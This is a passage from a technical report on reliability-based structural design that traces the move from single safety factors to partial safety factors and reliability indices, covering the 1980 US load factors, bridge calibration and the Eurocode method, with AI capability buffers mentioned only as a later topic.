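# Reliability-based design and partial safety factors in structural codes, and their use as a model for AI capability buffers

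## From one safety factor to a reliability index

Structural codes set how strong a building or bridge has to be. Nobody knows exactly how much snow a roof will carry in its lifetime, how strong a batch of concrete will turn out, or how far a real column will depart from the formula for columns, so engineers make structures stronger than the expected loads require. For most of the twentieth century, code writers set this extra strength with a single number, the factor of safety. Since the 1970s they have increasingly used several numbers, called partial safety factors, one for each main source of uncertainty. They choose these factors so that structures come close to a stated level of reliability, an approach called reliability-based design. AI developers and regulators also keep margins below the levels of ability they consider dangerous, and the later cases are about whether those margins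 could be split in a similar way.

### One factor on the stress

The older method is allowable-stress design. An engineer calculates the stresses that the loads expected in ordinary service would cause if every part behaved elastically, springing back once the load was removed. No stress may exceed a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material gives way. If that fraction is 60 percent, the factor of safety is 1/0.6, or 5/3.

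*Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, 1980) lists some of the fractions of material strength that American designers used. Compact steel beams could be stressed in bending to 0.66 of their yield stress. The 1951 concrete code allowed between 0.225 and 0.45 of the concrete's strength, and timber designers used 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, flawless specimens. The spread reflects engineers' rough sense of how much each material varies. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the 1980 work, later wrote in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that a factor of 5/3 was a value judgment based on experience, and that no one knew what risk of failure went with it.

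Ellingwood thinks judgment of this kind works well while technology changes slowly, because code writers have time to learn from failures. The method is also easy to use, and low stresses kept sagging, cracking and vibration small without separate checks, at least until stronger steels and concretes arrived after about 1950.

The weakness of a single safety factor is that it treats the well-known and poorly known parts of a load alike. Consider two concrete roofs designed with the same allowable stress and the same snow load. One is a slab on beams, and the other is a folded plate, a thin creased shell that weighs much less. An engineer can calculate the weight of either roof closely from its dimensions, but snow is far harder to predict. Suppose the design snow load is 20 units on both roofs, and the heavy roof weighs 80 units and the light one 20. A safety factor of 5/3 gives the heavy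 roof a strength of 167 units, so it can carry 87 units of snow, more than four times the design value. The light roof has a strength of 67 units, so it can carry 47 units of snow, only 2.3 times the design value. The light roof is therefore more likely to fail, even though both roofs have the same safety factor.

A single safety factor is even more misleading when one load counteracts another. The National Bureau of Standards gave the example of a wall whose weight helps it resist wind. The weight puts 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression on the windward edge, and the design wind puts 500 psi of tension on it, leaving a net tension of 100 psi. The material can withstand 200 psi of tension, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is 20 percent higher than expected, its tension rises to 600 psi, the net tension reaches 200 psi, and the wall cracks. Investigators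 blamed this mechanism for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

Even within one code, designs based on a single safety factor could differ widely in safety. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), sized the same two-span steel floor beam under both parts of the American steel specification of 1978. Part 1 used allowable stresses. Part 2 multiplied the loads by a single factor of 1.7 and compared the result with the load at which the beam would collapse by yielding. The reliability index, a safety measure explained later in this section, was 5.6 for the allowable-stress beam and 3.5 for the other, although the profession regarded both designs as equally acceptable.

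A more basic objection is that the size of the factor depends on how the engineer sets up the calculation. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, consider a concrete beam that carries a compressive force along its length as well as bending. To calculate the bending moment, the engineer has to choose an axis, and the centre of the section and the line of the reinforcement are both natural choices. Moving the axis adds the same amount to the moment the beam can resist and to the moment the loads produce. If these are 50 and 25, the factor is 2. Adding 25 to each makes it 75/50, or 1.5, for the same beam under the same load. Shifting the axis can produce any factor above 1. Only a factor of exactly 1, where the beam is about to fail, stays the same. A code that requires a factor of 2 must therefore also specify the formula for strength, which makes it awkward to adopt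 a better formula later.

### Limit states and the general check

The newer codes start from that fixed point. A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer does its job. Ditlevsen and Madsen explain it with a rope that hangs from a hook and carries a weight. The rope reaches one limit state when the weight equals the rope's strength. If the weight must also stay within a certain distance of its original height, the rope reaches a second limit state when it has stretched that far. This second limit depends on the rope's length, thickness and stiffness, not its strength. If the hook might also fail, the relevant strength is that of the rope or the hook, whichever is weaker.

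Engineers sort limit states into two kinds. Ultimate limit states concern collapse or loss of strength, such as overturning, buckling, fracture, or the spread of a local failure through the building. Serviceability limit states concern use, such as floors that sag or shake and walls that crack. Codes tolerate a higher chance of a serviceability failure because it endangers fewer lives. Serviceability can matter more in some structures, though, and the designer of a water tank may well start with leakage and check strength afterwards. In this literature, "failure" means passing whichever limit state is under discussion, which often involves no collapse.

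For each limit state the engineer compares two quantities in the same units. The resistance, R, is what a member can carry. The load effect, Q, is what the loads demand of it, for example the bending moment that snow causes at the middle of a beam. The check is that the factored resistance is at least the effect of the factored loads:

φRₙ ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Here Rₙ is the resistance calculated from the code's formula for the specified material, and each Q is the effect of one kind of load, such as the structure's own weight (dead load), people and furniture (live load), wind or snow. The resistance factor φ is usually below one and the load factors γ are usually above one. With several factors, a code committee can put a larger one on snow than on dead weight, which addresses the problem of the two roofs. It can also put a factor below one on a weight that helps hold a wall down, and use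 a lower φ where the formula is less accurate. The draft steel specification that Galambos described had φ = 0.85 for beams and 0.75 for columns, because beam theory is more accurate than column theory.

European codes arrange the same check a little differently. The designer starts from characteristic values, each set at a stated fractile of its distribution. The characteristic strength is often the value that only 5 percent of specimens fall below, and the characteristic wind or snow load is commonly the level with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any one year. The designer divides the characteristic strength by one partial factor and multiplies the characteristic load by another to get design values. The design passes if the design resistance is at least as large as the design load effect.

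American codes already contained several factors before anyone calculated them from statistics. In the 1970s the concrete code required 0.9R ≥ 1.4D + 1.7L, with D for dead load and L for live load, while Part 2 of the steel specification required R ≥ 1.7(D + L). Only the concrete rule gave live load a larger factor than dead load. Committees had chosen these numbers more or less by judgment. They used statistics to set the basic wind speeds and snow loads but, as the National Bureau of Standards pointed out, not to set the factors applied to them. To choose factors more systematically, a committee needs a measure of how safe a design is.

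### Deriving the index

Treat R and Q as random variables, each with a mean and a standard deviation (σ), and assume for now that they are independent. Define the safety margin M = R − Q. The member fails when M is below zero. The mean of the margin is

mean M = mean R − mean Q.

Its variance is the sum of the two variances, since an unlucky resistance and an unlucky load both eat into the margin, so its standard deviation is √(σR² + σQ²). The reliability index, β, is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation:

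β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σR² + σQ²)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. Adding a fixed 25 to both R and Q, as in the beam with the movable axis, changes the factor of safety but not β, because the difference between R and Q and the spread of that difference stay the same.

If R and Q follow normal distributions, their difference does too, and the probability of failure follows directly. It is the area of the normal curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the mean:

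failure probability = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A β of 2 corresponds to about 2 in 100, a β of 3 to about 1 in 1,000, and a β of 4 to about 3 in 100,000. Galambos gave the rule of thumb that each extra unit of β cuts the probability very roughly tenfold, and found typical values between 2 and 6. The normal curve actually falls faster than that: the step from 3 to 4 cuts the probability about fortyfold. The relation also works backwards. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international expert group, defines the index in its model code, JCSS's *Reliability*, as β = −Φ⁻¹(failure probability), so that a failure probability from any method of calculation has a matching β.

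An example shows what the index adds. A member has a mean resistance of 50, with a coefficient of variation (V, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.10, and the mean load effect is 25. The ratio of the means, called the central safety factor, is 2 whether the load has a large or a small spread.

| | Variable load | Steady load |
|---|---|---|
| V of the load effect | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| σR | 5.0 | 5.0 |
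| σQ | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| σ of the margin | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Central safety factor | 2 | 2 |
| β | 25/8.0 = 3.1 | 25/5.6 = 4.5 |
| Failure probability | about 9 in 10,000 | about 4 in a million |

The member under the variable load is more than 200 times as likely to fail, a difference that the factor of safety does not reflect. These spreads are realistic. Galambos reported a V of 0.10 for dead load, 0.25 for the largest live load in 50 years and 0.26 for the largest snow load, so the table roughly compares a member that carries only dead weight with one that carries only snow.

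A designer can also choose β first and calculate the safety factor it requires. To give the member under the variable load the same β of 4.5, with the same relative scatter in its strength, the designer would need to raise its mean resistance from 50 to about 65, a central factor of 2.6. If a β of 3.1 were enough for both members, the one under the steady load would need a factor of only about 1.6. The lower factor would save material, and cost is a good part of the reason engineers became interested in reliability-based design.

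The same arithmetic shows why codes use characteristic values instead of means. Ditlevsen and Madsen hold β at 4 and give R and Q equal coefficients of variation. As these rise from 0.10 to 0.15, the required central factor rises from 1.84 to 2.76. If the code instead compares a low strength (the 5 percent fractile) with a high load (the 98 percent fractile), the required factor rises only from 1.27 to 1.59, because the fractiles already account for much of the scatter. A committee that wants one factor for many situations is therefore better off using characteristic values.

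Normal distributions have an awkward feature, which is that they allow negative strengths. This does no harm while the scatter is small. As the V of the resistance approaches 1/β, however, the required factor runs off to infinity. With a target of 4 this happens at V = 0.25, where no amount of extra material would satisfy the formula. Ditlevsen and Madsen consider the normal model hardly reasonable for resistances with V above about 0.15. A common alternative is to assume that R and Q are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normal, so neither can be negative. Failure is then the event ln(R/Q) < 0, and for modest scatter the index is approximately

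β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(VR² + VQ²)

For the example, this formula gives a β of about 2.6 under the variable load and 4.9 under the steady one, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5 in 1,000 and 5 in 10 million. With the same means and standard deviations as before, the first probability is more than five times as high and the second is about an eighth of what it was. Some of the rise under the variable load comes from the approximation. Data on strengths and loads are seldom good enough to show which distribution is right far out in the tail. Under both formulas, the steady load is much safer, and most engineers want β for that kind of comparison. The National Bureau of Standards called a failure probability calculated from such limited data "notional". This report returns to the meaning of such numbers when it discusses designs that rest on only a few tests.

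A value of β also applies to a specific period. The load in the formula is usually the largest one in a year or in 50 years. The worst storm in 50 years is likely to be worse than the worst storm in one year, so the same roof has a lower β over the longer period.

### From Freudenthal to Hasofer and Lind

The idea of deriving safety factors from means and standard deviations goes back at least to M. Mayer in the 1920s. Civil engineers already knew the mathematics, because they learned the theory of errors for land surveying. According to Ditlevsen and Madsen, the idea had little effect for decades, mostly because a structure involves so many kinds of error that nobody saw how to add them up.

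Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), traced the revival to two committees that the British and American civil engineering societies set up soon after the Second World War. Each had at least one member with a background in aircraft design, where wartime work had shown that statistics could describe the scatter in materials and loads. The British committee published a short, practical report in 1955. The American findings came out in 1956 and included a paper by Alfred Freudenthal, a Columbia University professor whom Columbia Engineering's *Father of Structural Reliability* honours by that title. Freudenthal used the complete distributions of the resistance R and the load Q to calculate the probability of failure. One multiplies the chance of each possible load by the chance that the resistance is smaller than that load, then adds up the results. Freudenthal (1961)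 extended the analysis to redundant structures, which have more than one path for the load.

The theory was sound, but hardly anyone could use it in the 1950s because the integrals were difficult and the distributions were mostly unknown. Many people also held that a probability had to be an observable frequency, which left no place for an engineer's doubt about a formula, since that doubt does not vary from one beam to the next. Meanwhile, code writers adopted multiple safety factors without a theory to support them. Danish codes had a detailed system of partial factors in the 1950s, a Soviet specification used multiple factors, and the American Concrete Institute developed its own.

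In *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (1969), C. Allin Cornell combined the two lines of work. He proposed a code format whose theory needed only predicted means and measures of dispersion, not the full shape of the distributions, and which allowed for professional uncertainty as well as the measurable kind. A committee could estimate those numbers from test data where it had them and from judgment where it did not. Galambos defended the compromise by arguing that the old factor of safety treated nothing about safety as open to statistics, that Freudenthal's approach treated everything as open to statistics, and that the truth lay somewhere between. In a 1975 remark quoted by Ditlevsen and Madsen, Cornell suggested that progress might amount to refining the "rules for a game" that capture just enough reality to keep out bad practice.

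In 1972, Ove Ditlevsen pointed out a flaw in Cornell's index. When the limit state was more complicated than R − Q, the early method replaced it with a straight-line approximation around the mean values, and the result depended on how one wrote the equation. The National Bureau of Standards demonstrated this on a steel beam that carried a fixed bending moment, with some scatter in its yield stress and section modulus (the property of the cross-section that governs bending strength). Failure can be written as the bending strength falling below the moment or as the yield stress falling below the stress in the beam. These conditions are equivalent, but the first gave a β of 3.97 and the second gave 4.28.

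A. M. Hasofer and Niels Lind published a remedy in 1974. Their method rescales each variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The combinations of values at which the member just fails then form a line or a curved surface, and β is the shortest distance to it from the origin. This removes the ambiguity, because the same combinations fail however the equation is written. For the simple case of R − Q, the distance equals the formula derived above. For the steel beam, a computer search adjusted for the lognormal shape of the yield stress and found a β of 5.14 after a few iterations. The nearest point also shows which mix of high load and low strength is the most likely way to fail, and its direction from the origin gives the sensitivity factors behind the Eurocode's partial factors.

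Some design codes already used probabilistic methods, and others soon adopted them. In 1972 Galambos named Russia, Czechoslovakia and Mexico as countries whose design standards applied probability theory directly, and in 1974 Canada issued a steel specification with factors derived from the newer methods. Disasters added pressure to improve the codes. Ellingwood's account for NIST mentions the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the 1974 cyclone in Darwin and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow. Government investigators studied all three, and some of them exposed gaps in the codes of the time. The American load factors of 1980 came out of this period.

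### Levels of method

Designers using these codes never have to calculate β. Galambos divided the work into three levels. At Level I, design engineers apply fixed factors from the code. At Level II, code committees choose those factors by analysing means and standard deviations. Level III is full probabilistic analysis with complete distributions, which in 1981 was used for research and for special structures.

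*Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) describes a similar hierarchy now in the international standard ISO 2394, with one more consideration at the highest level. The lowest level, for ordinary structures, is semi-probabilistic design, which uses characteristic values and partial factors. When the uncertainties are unusual, engineers can use reliability-based design, in which they compute a failure probability and compare it with a target. When the consequences are exceptional too, they can use risk-informed decision making, in which they also count the costs of building and of failure and look for the design with the best expected outcome. Committees use each higher level to calibrate the ones below it. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* confirms that the Eurocodes, the common European codes, work at the semi-probabilistic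 level. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also covers full probabilistic and risk methods, partly for assessing existing structures and partly as background for calibration.

A set of fixed factors is simple to use, but it has to serve thousands of structures that nobody has yet designed, so code writers assume typical uncertainties and consequences. The wider the class of structures, the less exactly the factors fit any one of them. The factors also apply to only one member and one mode of failure at a time. A building that loses a beam stays up only if the load has another path, and JCSS asks for a separate analysis of the whole system to check this.

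## The American load factors of 1980

By the late 1970s engineers could derive safety factors from statistics, but in the United States each material still had its own code, whose committee chose its own load factors. In 1978 Pinkham and Hansell presented draft steel rules in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*. The draft multiplied dead load by 1.1 and live load by 1.4, then multiplied the sum by another 1.1 to allow for errors in structural analysis. The concrete code used 1.4 for dead load and 1.7 for live load. The steel draft also started from average loads instead of the loads in the building code. Most buildings mix materials, so the designer of a steel frame with concrete floors would have had to work out the same loads twice.

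Galambos, who led the steel research, wrote that the loads had turned out to be the hard part and were too big a question for a committee concerned with one material. The obvious place for load factors shared by all materials was American National Standard A58, which set design loads for buildings of every kind. The National Bureau of Standards ran the A58 committee's secretariat. According to NIST, Bruce Ellingwood of the Bureau took on the job in 1978 and brought in Galambos, C. Allin Cornell and James MacGregor, a concrete specialist at the University of Alberta. They worked together at the Bureau in the summer of 1979, and their report came out in June 1980 as Special Publication 577.

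### How safe were existing designs?

The four engineers first calculated the reliability index, β, for members that just satisfied the 1979 codes. This required the average and scatter of every strength and load.

For strength, they multiplied three ratios: delivered material properties to specified ones, real dimensions to handbook dimensions, and test results to the design formula's predictions. For a compact steel beam, which is stocky enough to yield before it buckles, the ratios averaged 1.05, 1.00 and 1.02, so the average beam was 1.07 times as strong as calculated. The coefficients of variation were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.06, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.13 for the whole beam.

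They compared the largest load expected in 50 years with the load in the A58 standard. On average, the 50-year maximum was 0.82 times the standard's snow load and 0.78 times its wind load. The coefficient of variation was 0.26 for snow, 0.37 for wind and above 1 for earthquakes. Where data were lacking, they used professional judgment.

The National Bureau of Standards report contains hundreds of results. These are typical:

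| Member and loading | β under the 1979 codes |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, dead load and snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam in bending, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam in bending, dead load and snow | 3.1 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum steel stirrups | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam, dead and live load | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
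| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
| Steel or concrete beam, mostly wind | about 2 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Steel and concrete beams had similar values of β, although different committees had written their codes. Masonry had much higher values, because test walls carried several times the load that the code assumed they could. Within any one type of member, β fell as live load or snow grew relative to dead load, as in the example of the two roofs. Pinkham and Hansell had already found this in simple steel beams, where β ranged from about 2.6 to 3.4 depending on the load and the floor area. They described the safety of existing practice as adequate but "surprisingly variable".

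The low values for wind came from an allowance in the codes for combined loads. When a combination included wind or earthquake, every code in the survey either allowed stresses a third higher or required only three quarters of the factored load, because the largest wind and the largest live load seldom occur together. But designers could use the allowance even when nearly all the load came from wind and there was little live load to coincide with it.

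Location also mattered for earthquakes. A typical 50-year earthquake load was about 0.67 of the code's design load in Los Angeles and 0.4 of it in Boston, so the Los Angeles beam had a smaller safety margin. A β of 1.5 corresponds to a notional probability of about 7 percent of exceeding the limit state in 50 years, and a β of 2.0 to about 2 percent. For a steel beam, exceeding the limit state means yielding across its full depth, which the building may well survive.

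### Targets, and a debate left open

The four then chose round target values of β from this record: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for those with earthquake. These targets correspond to notional failure probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, 6 in 1,000 and 4 in 100 over 50 years. The four argued that beams and columns with a β of 2.5 to 3.0 were common across much of the country and that the profession generally considered them satisfactory.

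It is awkward for a safety standard to accept a failure probability 30 times as high for earthquakes as for snow. The four saw several reasons why the gap might be smaller than it looked, none of which the calculation included. Cladding and partitions carry some of the wind load, although designers ignore them. Wind and earthquakes also act on the whole structure, so the load is shared by many members, which are unlikely to all be weaker than average.

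They put four possible responses to the profession:

- show by analysis or tests that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were already conservative;
- show that gravity loads had more safety than they needed, if that was the case;
- explain why a lower level of safety was right for wind and earthquakes;
- raise the wind and earthquake loads, or their factors, until the reliability matched.

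The four saw arguments for and against each of these, and thought their report was the wrong place to settle a question for the whole profession. There was also a practical obstacle, because A58 was a consensus standard and any change had to win a ballot of researchers, code officials, industry and trade associations. Voters might have rejected the common load factors along with a proposal that made every building on the West Coast more expensive. But leaving the debate open favored the lower targets, because they went into the factors in the meantime.

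### From targets to factors

Once a target reliability is set, a computer can calculate the exact strength a member needs for any mix of loads. The load factors that would produce this strength vary with the mix. For steel and concrete beams, the ideal factor on dead load stayed near 1.1, while the ideal factor on live load or snow rose with that load's share of the total.

A usable code has to fix the factors, so it will miss the target for some mixes. The four looked for the set that missed by least. For each mix they took the difference between the strength that the fixed factors require and the strength that hits the target, squared it, and weighted it by how common the mix was. They then minimised the sum:

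sum of pᵢ × (exact strength − strength from fixed factors)²

Here pᵢ is the weight of mix i. For steel beams, most of the weighting went to live loads between one and two times the dead load. Concrete beams are heavier, so most of the weighting went to live loads between half and one times the dead load. The four estimated the weights themselves, with little data. Squaring the difference penalises an overstrong member as much as an understrong one. The four knew of alternatives, such as a heavier penalty on the unsafe side, but chose the simple version for a first attempt.

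The final choice of factors again involved judgment. The four set the dead load factor at 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept 1.1. With 1.2 fixed, the best live load factor for a steel beam was 2.10, with a resistance factor φ of 0.96. But they wanted φ for bending to be around 0.80 to 0.85, to leave the material committees room for later adjustments. Lower load factors with a lower φ can give much the same strength. A live load factor of either 1.6 or 1.7 brought φ into about the right range, and they chose 1.6.

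In the best-fitting set the live load factor was 1.75 times the dead load factor, but in the published set it is only 1.33 times. The published factors therefore distinguish less between steady and variable loads than the statistical analysis supported, and keep a little of the equal treatment that the old single safety factor gave them.

The results, with S for snow, W for wind and E for earthquake, were:

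- 1.4D
- 1.2D + 1.6L
- 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W)
- 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L
- 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S)
- 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E)

A member has to satisfy every load combination. The first matters only when there is almost no live load. The factors below one on a second variable load reflect the small chance that two loads peak together. The last combination covers cases like a wall whose weight holds it down against the wind, where the danger is that the dead load is lighter than expected. The four considered giving earthquakes the same 1.3 factor as wind for simplicity, but decided against it because earthquake loads vary much more than wind loads.

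### What the material committees decide

The load factors apply to every material. The four left the choice of φ to the committees for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, which knew their materials better, and gave them charts that linked φ to β. For a material whose average strength is 1.10 times the calculated value, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, a φ of 0.80 gives a β between 2.8 and 3.1, depending on the mix of loads. Lowering φ to 0.70 raises β to between 3.3 and 3.8.

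A committee can use this freedom to require more safety where a failure would come without warning. In their worked example for concrete, the four set a target of 3.0 for beams that sag visibly before they fail and 3.5 for sudden failures. For shear in beams with minimum stirrups, where existing designs reached only 2.0, the higher target required a φ of 0.60 to 0.64. Pinkham and Hansell reported a target of 4.5 for steel connections, against 3.0 for the members they join, because designers had traditionally made connections stronger.

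Galambos's two-span floor beam, the earlier example of uneven safety, shows how the new rules work. Each span is 28 feet long, and the beams are 32 feet apart. The floor weighs 57.5 pounds per square foot. The code reduces the office live load from 50 to 30 pounds per square foot because the area is so large.

1. The factored dead load is 1.2 × 57.5 × 32 = 2,208 pounds per foot of beam, and the factored live load is 1.6 × 30 × 32 = 1,536. Together they make 3,744.
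2. For this layout the required bending strength is the load times the span squared, divided by 11.66, or about 252,000 foot-pounds.
3. Dividing by a φ of 0.85 and by the steel's yield stress of 36,000 psi gives a required section modulus of 99 cubic inches.
4. The designer picks a standard section, the W18×50, which has 101.

To find β, one compares averages. The average bending strength of this beam is about 336,000 foot-pounds and the average load effect is 194,000, with coefficients of variation of 0.13 and 0.11. The lognormal formula gives

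β = ln(336/194) / √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 3.2

Galambos printed 3.5 because he used 1.17 for the ratio of average to calculated strength, while the test data in his article give 1.11. The same correction lowers his figures for the two older designs, from 5.6 to 5.3 for the allowable-stress beam and from 3.5 to 3.2 for the beam designed under Part 2 of the 1978 steel specification. The allowable-stress beam still has the higher figure. Part 2 had already led to the same W18×50, so the new method did not change the beam in this case, but the designer's committee now knew roughly how safe it was.

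With φ at 0.85, a typical steel roof beam needed about 4 percent more strength than under the old rules, and a typical floor beam needed about 4 percent less. Beams that carried mostly wind load needed up to 18 percent more. In the Bureau's examples, the new rules narrowed the range of β for steel beams from 2.1–3.1 to 2.5–3.0.

### Does calibration copy old mistakes?

Engineers call this procedure calibration to existing practice. One objection is that if the old codes were wrong, targets taken from them will be wrong in the same way, but expressing them as numbers will make them look scientific.

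The record of past buildings is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who watched 1,000 beams for 50 years should expect about one failure at a β of 3 and most likely none at a β of 4, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Too much safety is even harder to notice, because nobody investigates a brick wall that hasn't failed. Galambos also pointed out that real failures come from errors and omissions, which β leaves out. A low failure rate therefore reflects good supervision as well as good safety factors.

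Most of these objections have a decent answer. Calibration copies the average of past practice, but much of what was wrong with past practice was the variation around that average. Concrete beams, for example, were much less safe in shear than in bending, though nobody had decided they should be. Once the four researchers had measured both on the same scale, the concrete committee could correct the difference.

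Calibration also protects against bad statistics. If the four overestimated the scatter in live loads, the β they calculated for old beams was too low, and so was the target they took from it. When they then worked forward from that target with the same statistics, the two errors largely cancelled, and the new beams came out about as strong as the old ones. If the target had instead been set without reference to existing beams, say at one failure in a million, an error in the tail of a distribution would have directly changed the size of the new beams. The errors cancel only if both steps use the same statistics, which is why the Bureau insisted on handling them consistently.

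The cancellation works only for structures that resemble those in the record. A new material or a growing load would bring errors that the old designs never contained. Relying on the cancellation also means assuming that the old designs were good enough, which was doubtful for earthquakes. The four defended the lower targets partly by saying that structures did not seem to have problems under wind and earthquake. Yet the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, one of the disasters that had exposed gaps in the codes, brought down part of a hospital. Experience is a reasonable guide for floors and roofs, which carry something close to their design load fairly often, but it is a weaker guide for earthquakes because few buildings have ever been through their design earthquake.

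Pinkham and Hansell also saw calibration as a way to save money, since designs much safer than average could be brought down to the average. That is sensible if the extra safety was accidental, but not if it was there for a reason that nobody wrote down.

### Adoption in buildings and bridges

The A58 committee adopted the load factors in the 1982 edition of its standard. *Probability Based Load Criteria* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982) presented the survey of existing practice to a wider readership the same year. In 1986 the American Institute of Steel Construction published a steel specification in the new format, load and resistance factor design (LRFD). The same load factors were added to timber and concrete standards in the mid-1990s. By then the American Society of Civil Engineers had taken over A58 and renamed it ASCE 7.

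Highway bridges needed their own calibration because the 1980 study had excluded traffic. Andrzej Nowak did it for AASHTO, the state highway officials' association, and described it in NCHRP Report 368. He wrote the report in 1991, but it wasn't published until 1999, and AASHTO had changed some of the factors in between. Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues reconstructed the work in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (2007).

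The target was a β of 3.5 over 75 years. The United States had no reliable data on truck weights, so Nowak used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, where surveyors had tried to pick out heavy ones. He treated them as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to 75 years. Estimates of how often two heavy trucks cross side by side rested largely on judgment. The terms of the project also excluded any growth in truck weights and any loss of strength with age.

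Under the final rule, designers multiply the weight of the structure by 1.25, the weight of the asphalt by 1.5 and the traffic load by 1.75. The code writers raised the traffic factor from 1.7 when they assumed 5,000 trucks a day instead of 1,000. The extra traffic raised the expected 75-year maximum load by only about 3 percent, because loads become rarer very quickly as they get heavier. Kulicki and colleagues report β values between 3.46 and 4.03 for girders designed to the finished code, a narrow range mostly above the target.

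That index applies to a single girder. The magazine ASPIRE puts the corresponding failure probability at 2 in 10,000 and explains that a whole bridge is safer, because neighbouring girders take up load when one begins to fail.

Much of the strength data for bridges came from the 1980 building study, including the allowance for errors in design formulas, which the bridge committee adopted on engineering judgment. Kulicki and colleagues noted that nobody had challenged those values by 2007. The worry about copying has some force here, since the bridge code inherited the building code's estimates along with its method. Nowak and Iatsko (2017) revisited the calibration in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* because its statistics dated from the 1970s and early 1980s, and they recommended new factors.

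### What ASCE 7 requires now

The wind factor has changed most visibly. It was 1.3 in 1980 and 1.6 by the 2005 edition of ASCE 7, and it has been 1.0 since the 2010 edition. Most of the rise to 1.6 compensated for a separate reduction factor the standard had begun to apply, 0.85 for most buildings, to account for the chance that the strongest wind comes from a harmless direction.

The drop to 1.0 did not weaken buildings either, as Zhou and Fong (2026), in *Lost in Load Factors*, explain. The older editions had a map of wind speeds with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded each year, called 50-year winds, and designers multiplied the resulting pressure by 1.6. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so this amounts to a speed about 1.26 times as high. For places without hurricanes, a formula fitted to long-term records relates the two speeds:

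speed of the T-year wind / speed of the 50-year wind = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T)

Setting the left side to 1.26 gives a T of about 700 years. The newer editions print the 700-year wind on the map for ordinary buildings, so no factor is needed. An ordinary building has about a 7 percent chance of experiencing a wind at least that strong in 50 years. The maps for other buildings use return periods from 300 years, for buildings whose failure would endanger few people, to 3,000 years, for essential facilities.

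The treatment of snow loads changed in the same way in 2022. The factor of 1.6 was based on the average behaviour of ground snow at eight sites, so it was too high in some regions and too low in others. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, there is now enough weather data and computing power to calculate a design snow load for each site that meets the target directly.

For ordinary buildings and failures that give warning, the 2022 edition sets that target at a β of 3.0, or 3 failures in 100,000 per year. Over 50 years, that is about 1.5 in 1,000, nearly the figure Ellingwood and his colleagues took from the floors and roofs of 1979. The target now covers wind as well as gravity loads, but earthquakes still have a separate one.

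## How the Eurocodes derive their partial factors

The American researchers of 1980 found their load factors by searching for the set that came closest to the target reliability across many designs. Committees can calibrate the Eurocodes the same way, but EN 1990, which contains the safety rules for all the other Eurocodes, also gives a shorter method. A committee divides the target reliability between strength and loads, then calculates each partial factor from its share. For ordinary buildings, the target is a reliability index (β) of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a notional failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

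### Splitting the margin at the design point

Take again the member with a mean resistance of 50 and a mean load effect of 25. Under the variable load, the standard deviations are 5 for the resistance and 6.25 for the load effect, and β is 3.12. The gap between the two means is β times the standard deviation of the margin, which is 8.0. One can write that standard deviation as a sum of two parts:

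√(σR² + σQ²) = αRσR + αQσQ

where αR = σR/√(σR² + σQ²) and αQ = σQ/√(σR² + σQ²). These are the sensitivity factors. Here αR is 0.62 and αQ is 0.78. Their squares always add up to one, and each square is that variable's share of the total variance, so strength accounts for 39 percent and the load for 61 percent. With the resistance terms on one side and the load terms on the other, the requirement becomes

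mean R − αRβσR ≥ mean Q + αQβσQ

The left side is the design value of the resistance and the right side is the design value of the load effect. Both equal 40.2 in this example. This pair of values is the design point, the most likely combination at which the member fails. It is the nearest point to the origin in Hasofer and Lind's picture. There, the strength is about 10 units below its average and the load is about 15 units above its average. For curved limit states, engineers find the design point with the first-order reliability method (FORM), which replaces the curve near that point with a straight line.

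Köhler (2020) points out in *Calibration* that each α depends on the standard deviations of both strength and load, so the two are not as separate as the formula makes them look. If the same member carries the steady load instead, with a standard deviation of 2.5, αR rises from 0.62 to 0.89. A steel committee therefore could not set a factor for steel without knowing what the steel would carry. σR also depends on the size of the member, which the designer is still trying to work out.

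### Fixed sensitivity factors

EN 1990 uses the same two sensitivity factors for every design, 0.8 for resistance and −0.7 for loads. The minus sign indicates that high loads are the dangerous ones, and the formulas here omit it. With a target reliability index of 3.8, the design resistance is 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean resistance, and the design load is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above the mean load. For normal variables, about 1 member in 850 would be weaker than its design resistance, and the largest load in 50 years would exceed the design load about 1 time in 250. Because the sensitivity factors are fixed, each code committee needs data only on its own subject, such as steel members or snow.

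The price is some accuracy. For normal variables, the β that a design really reaches is

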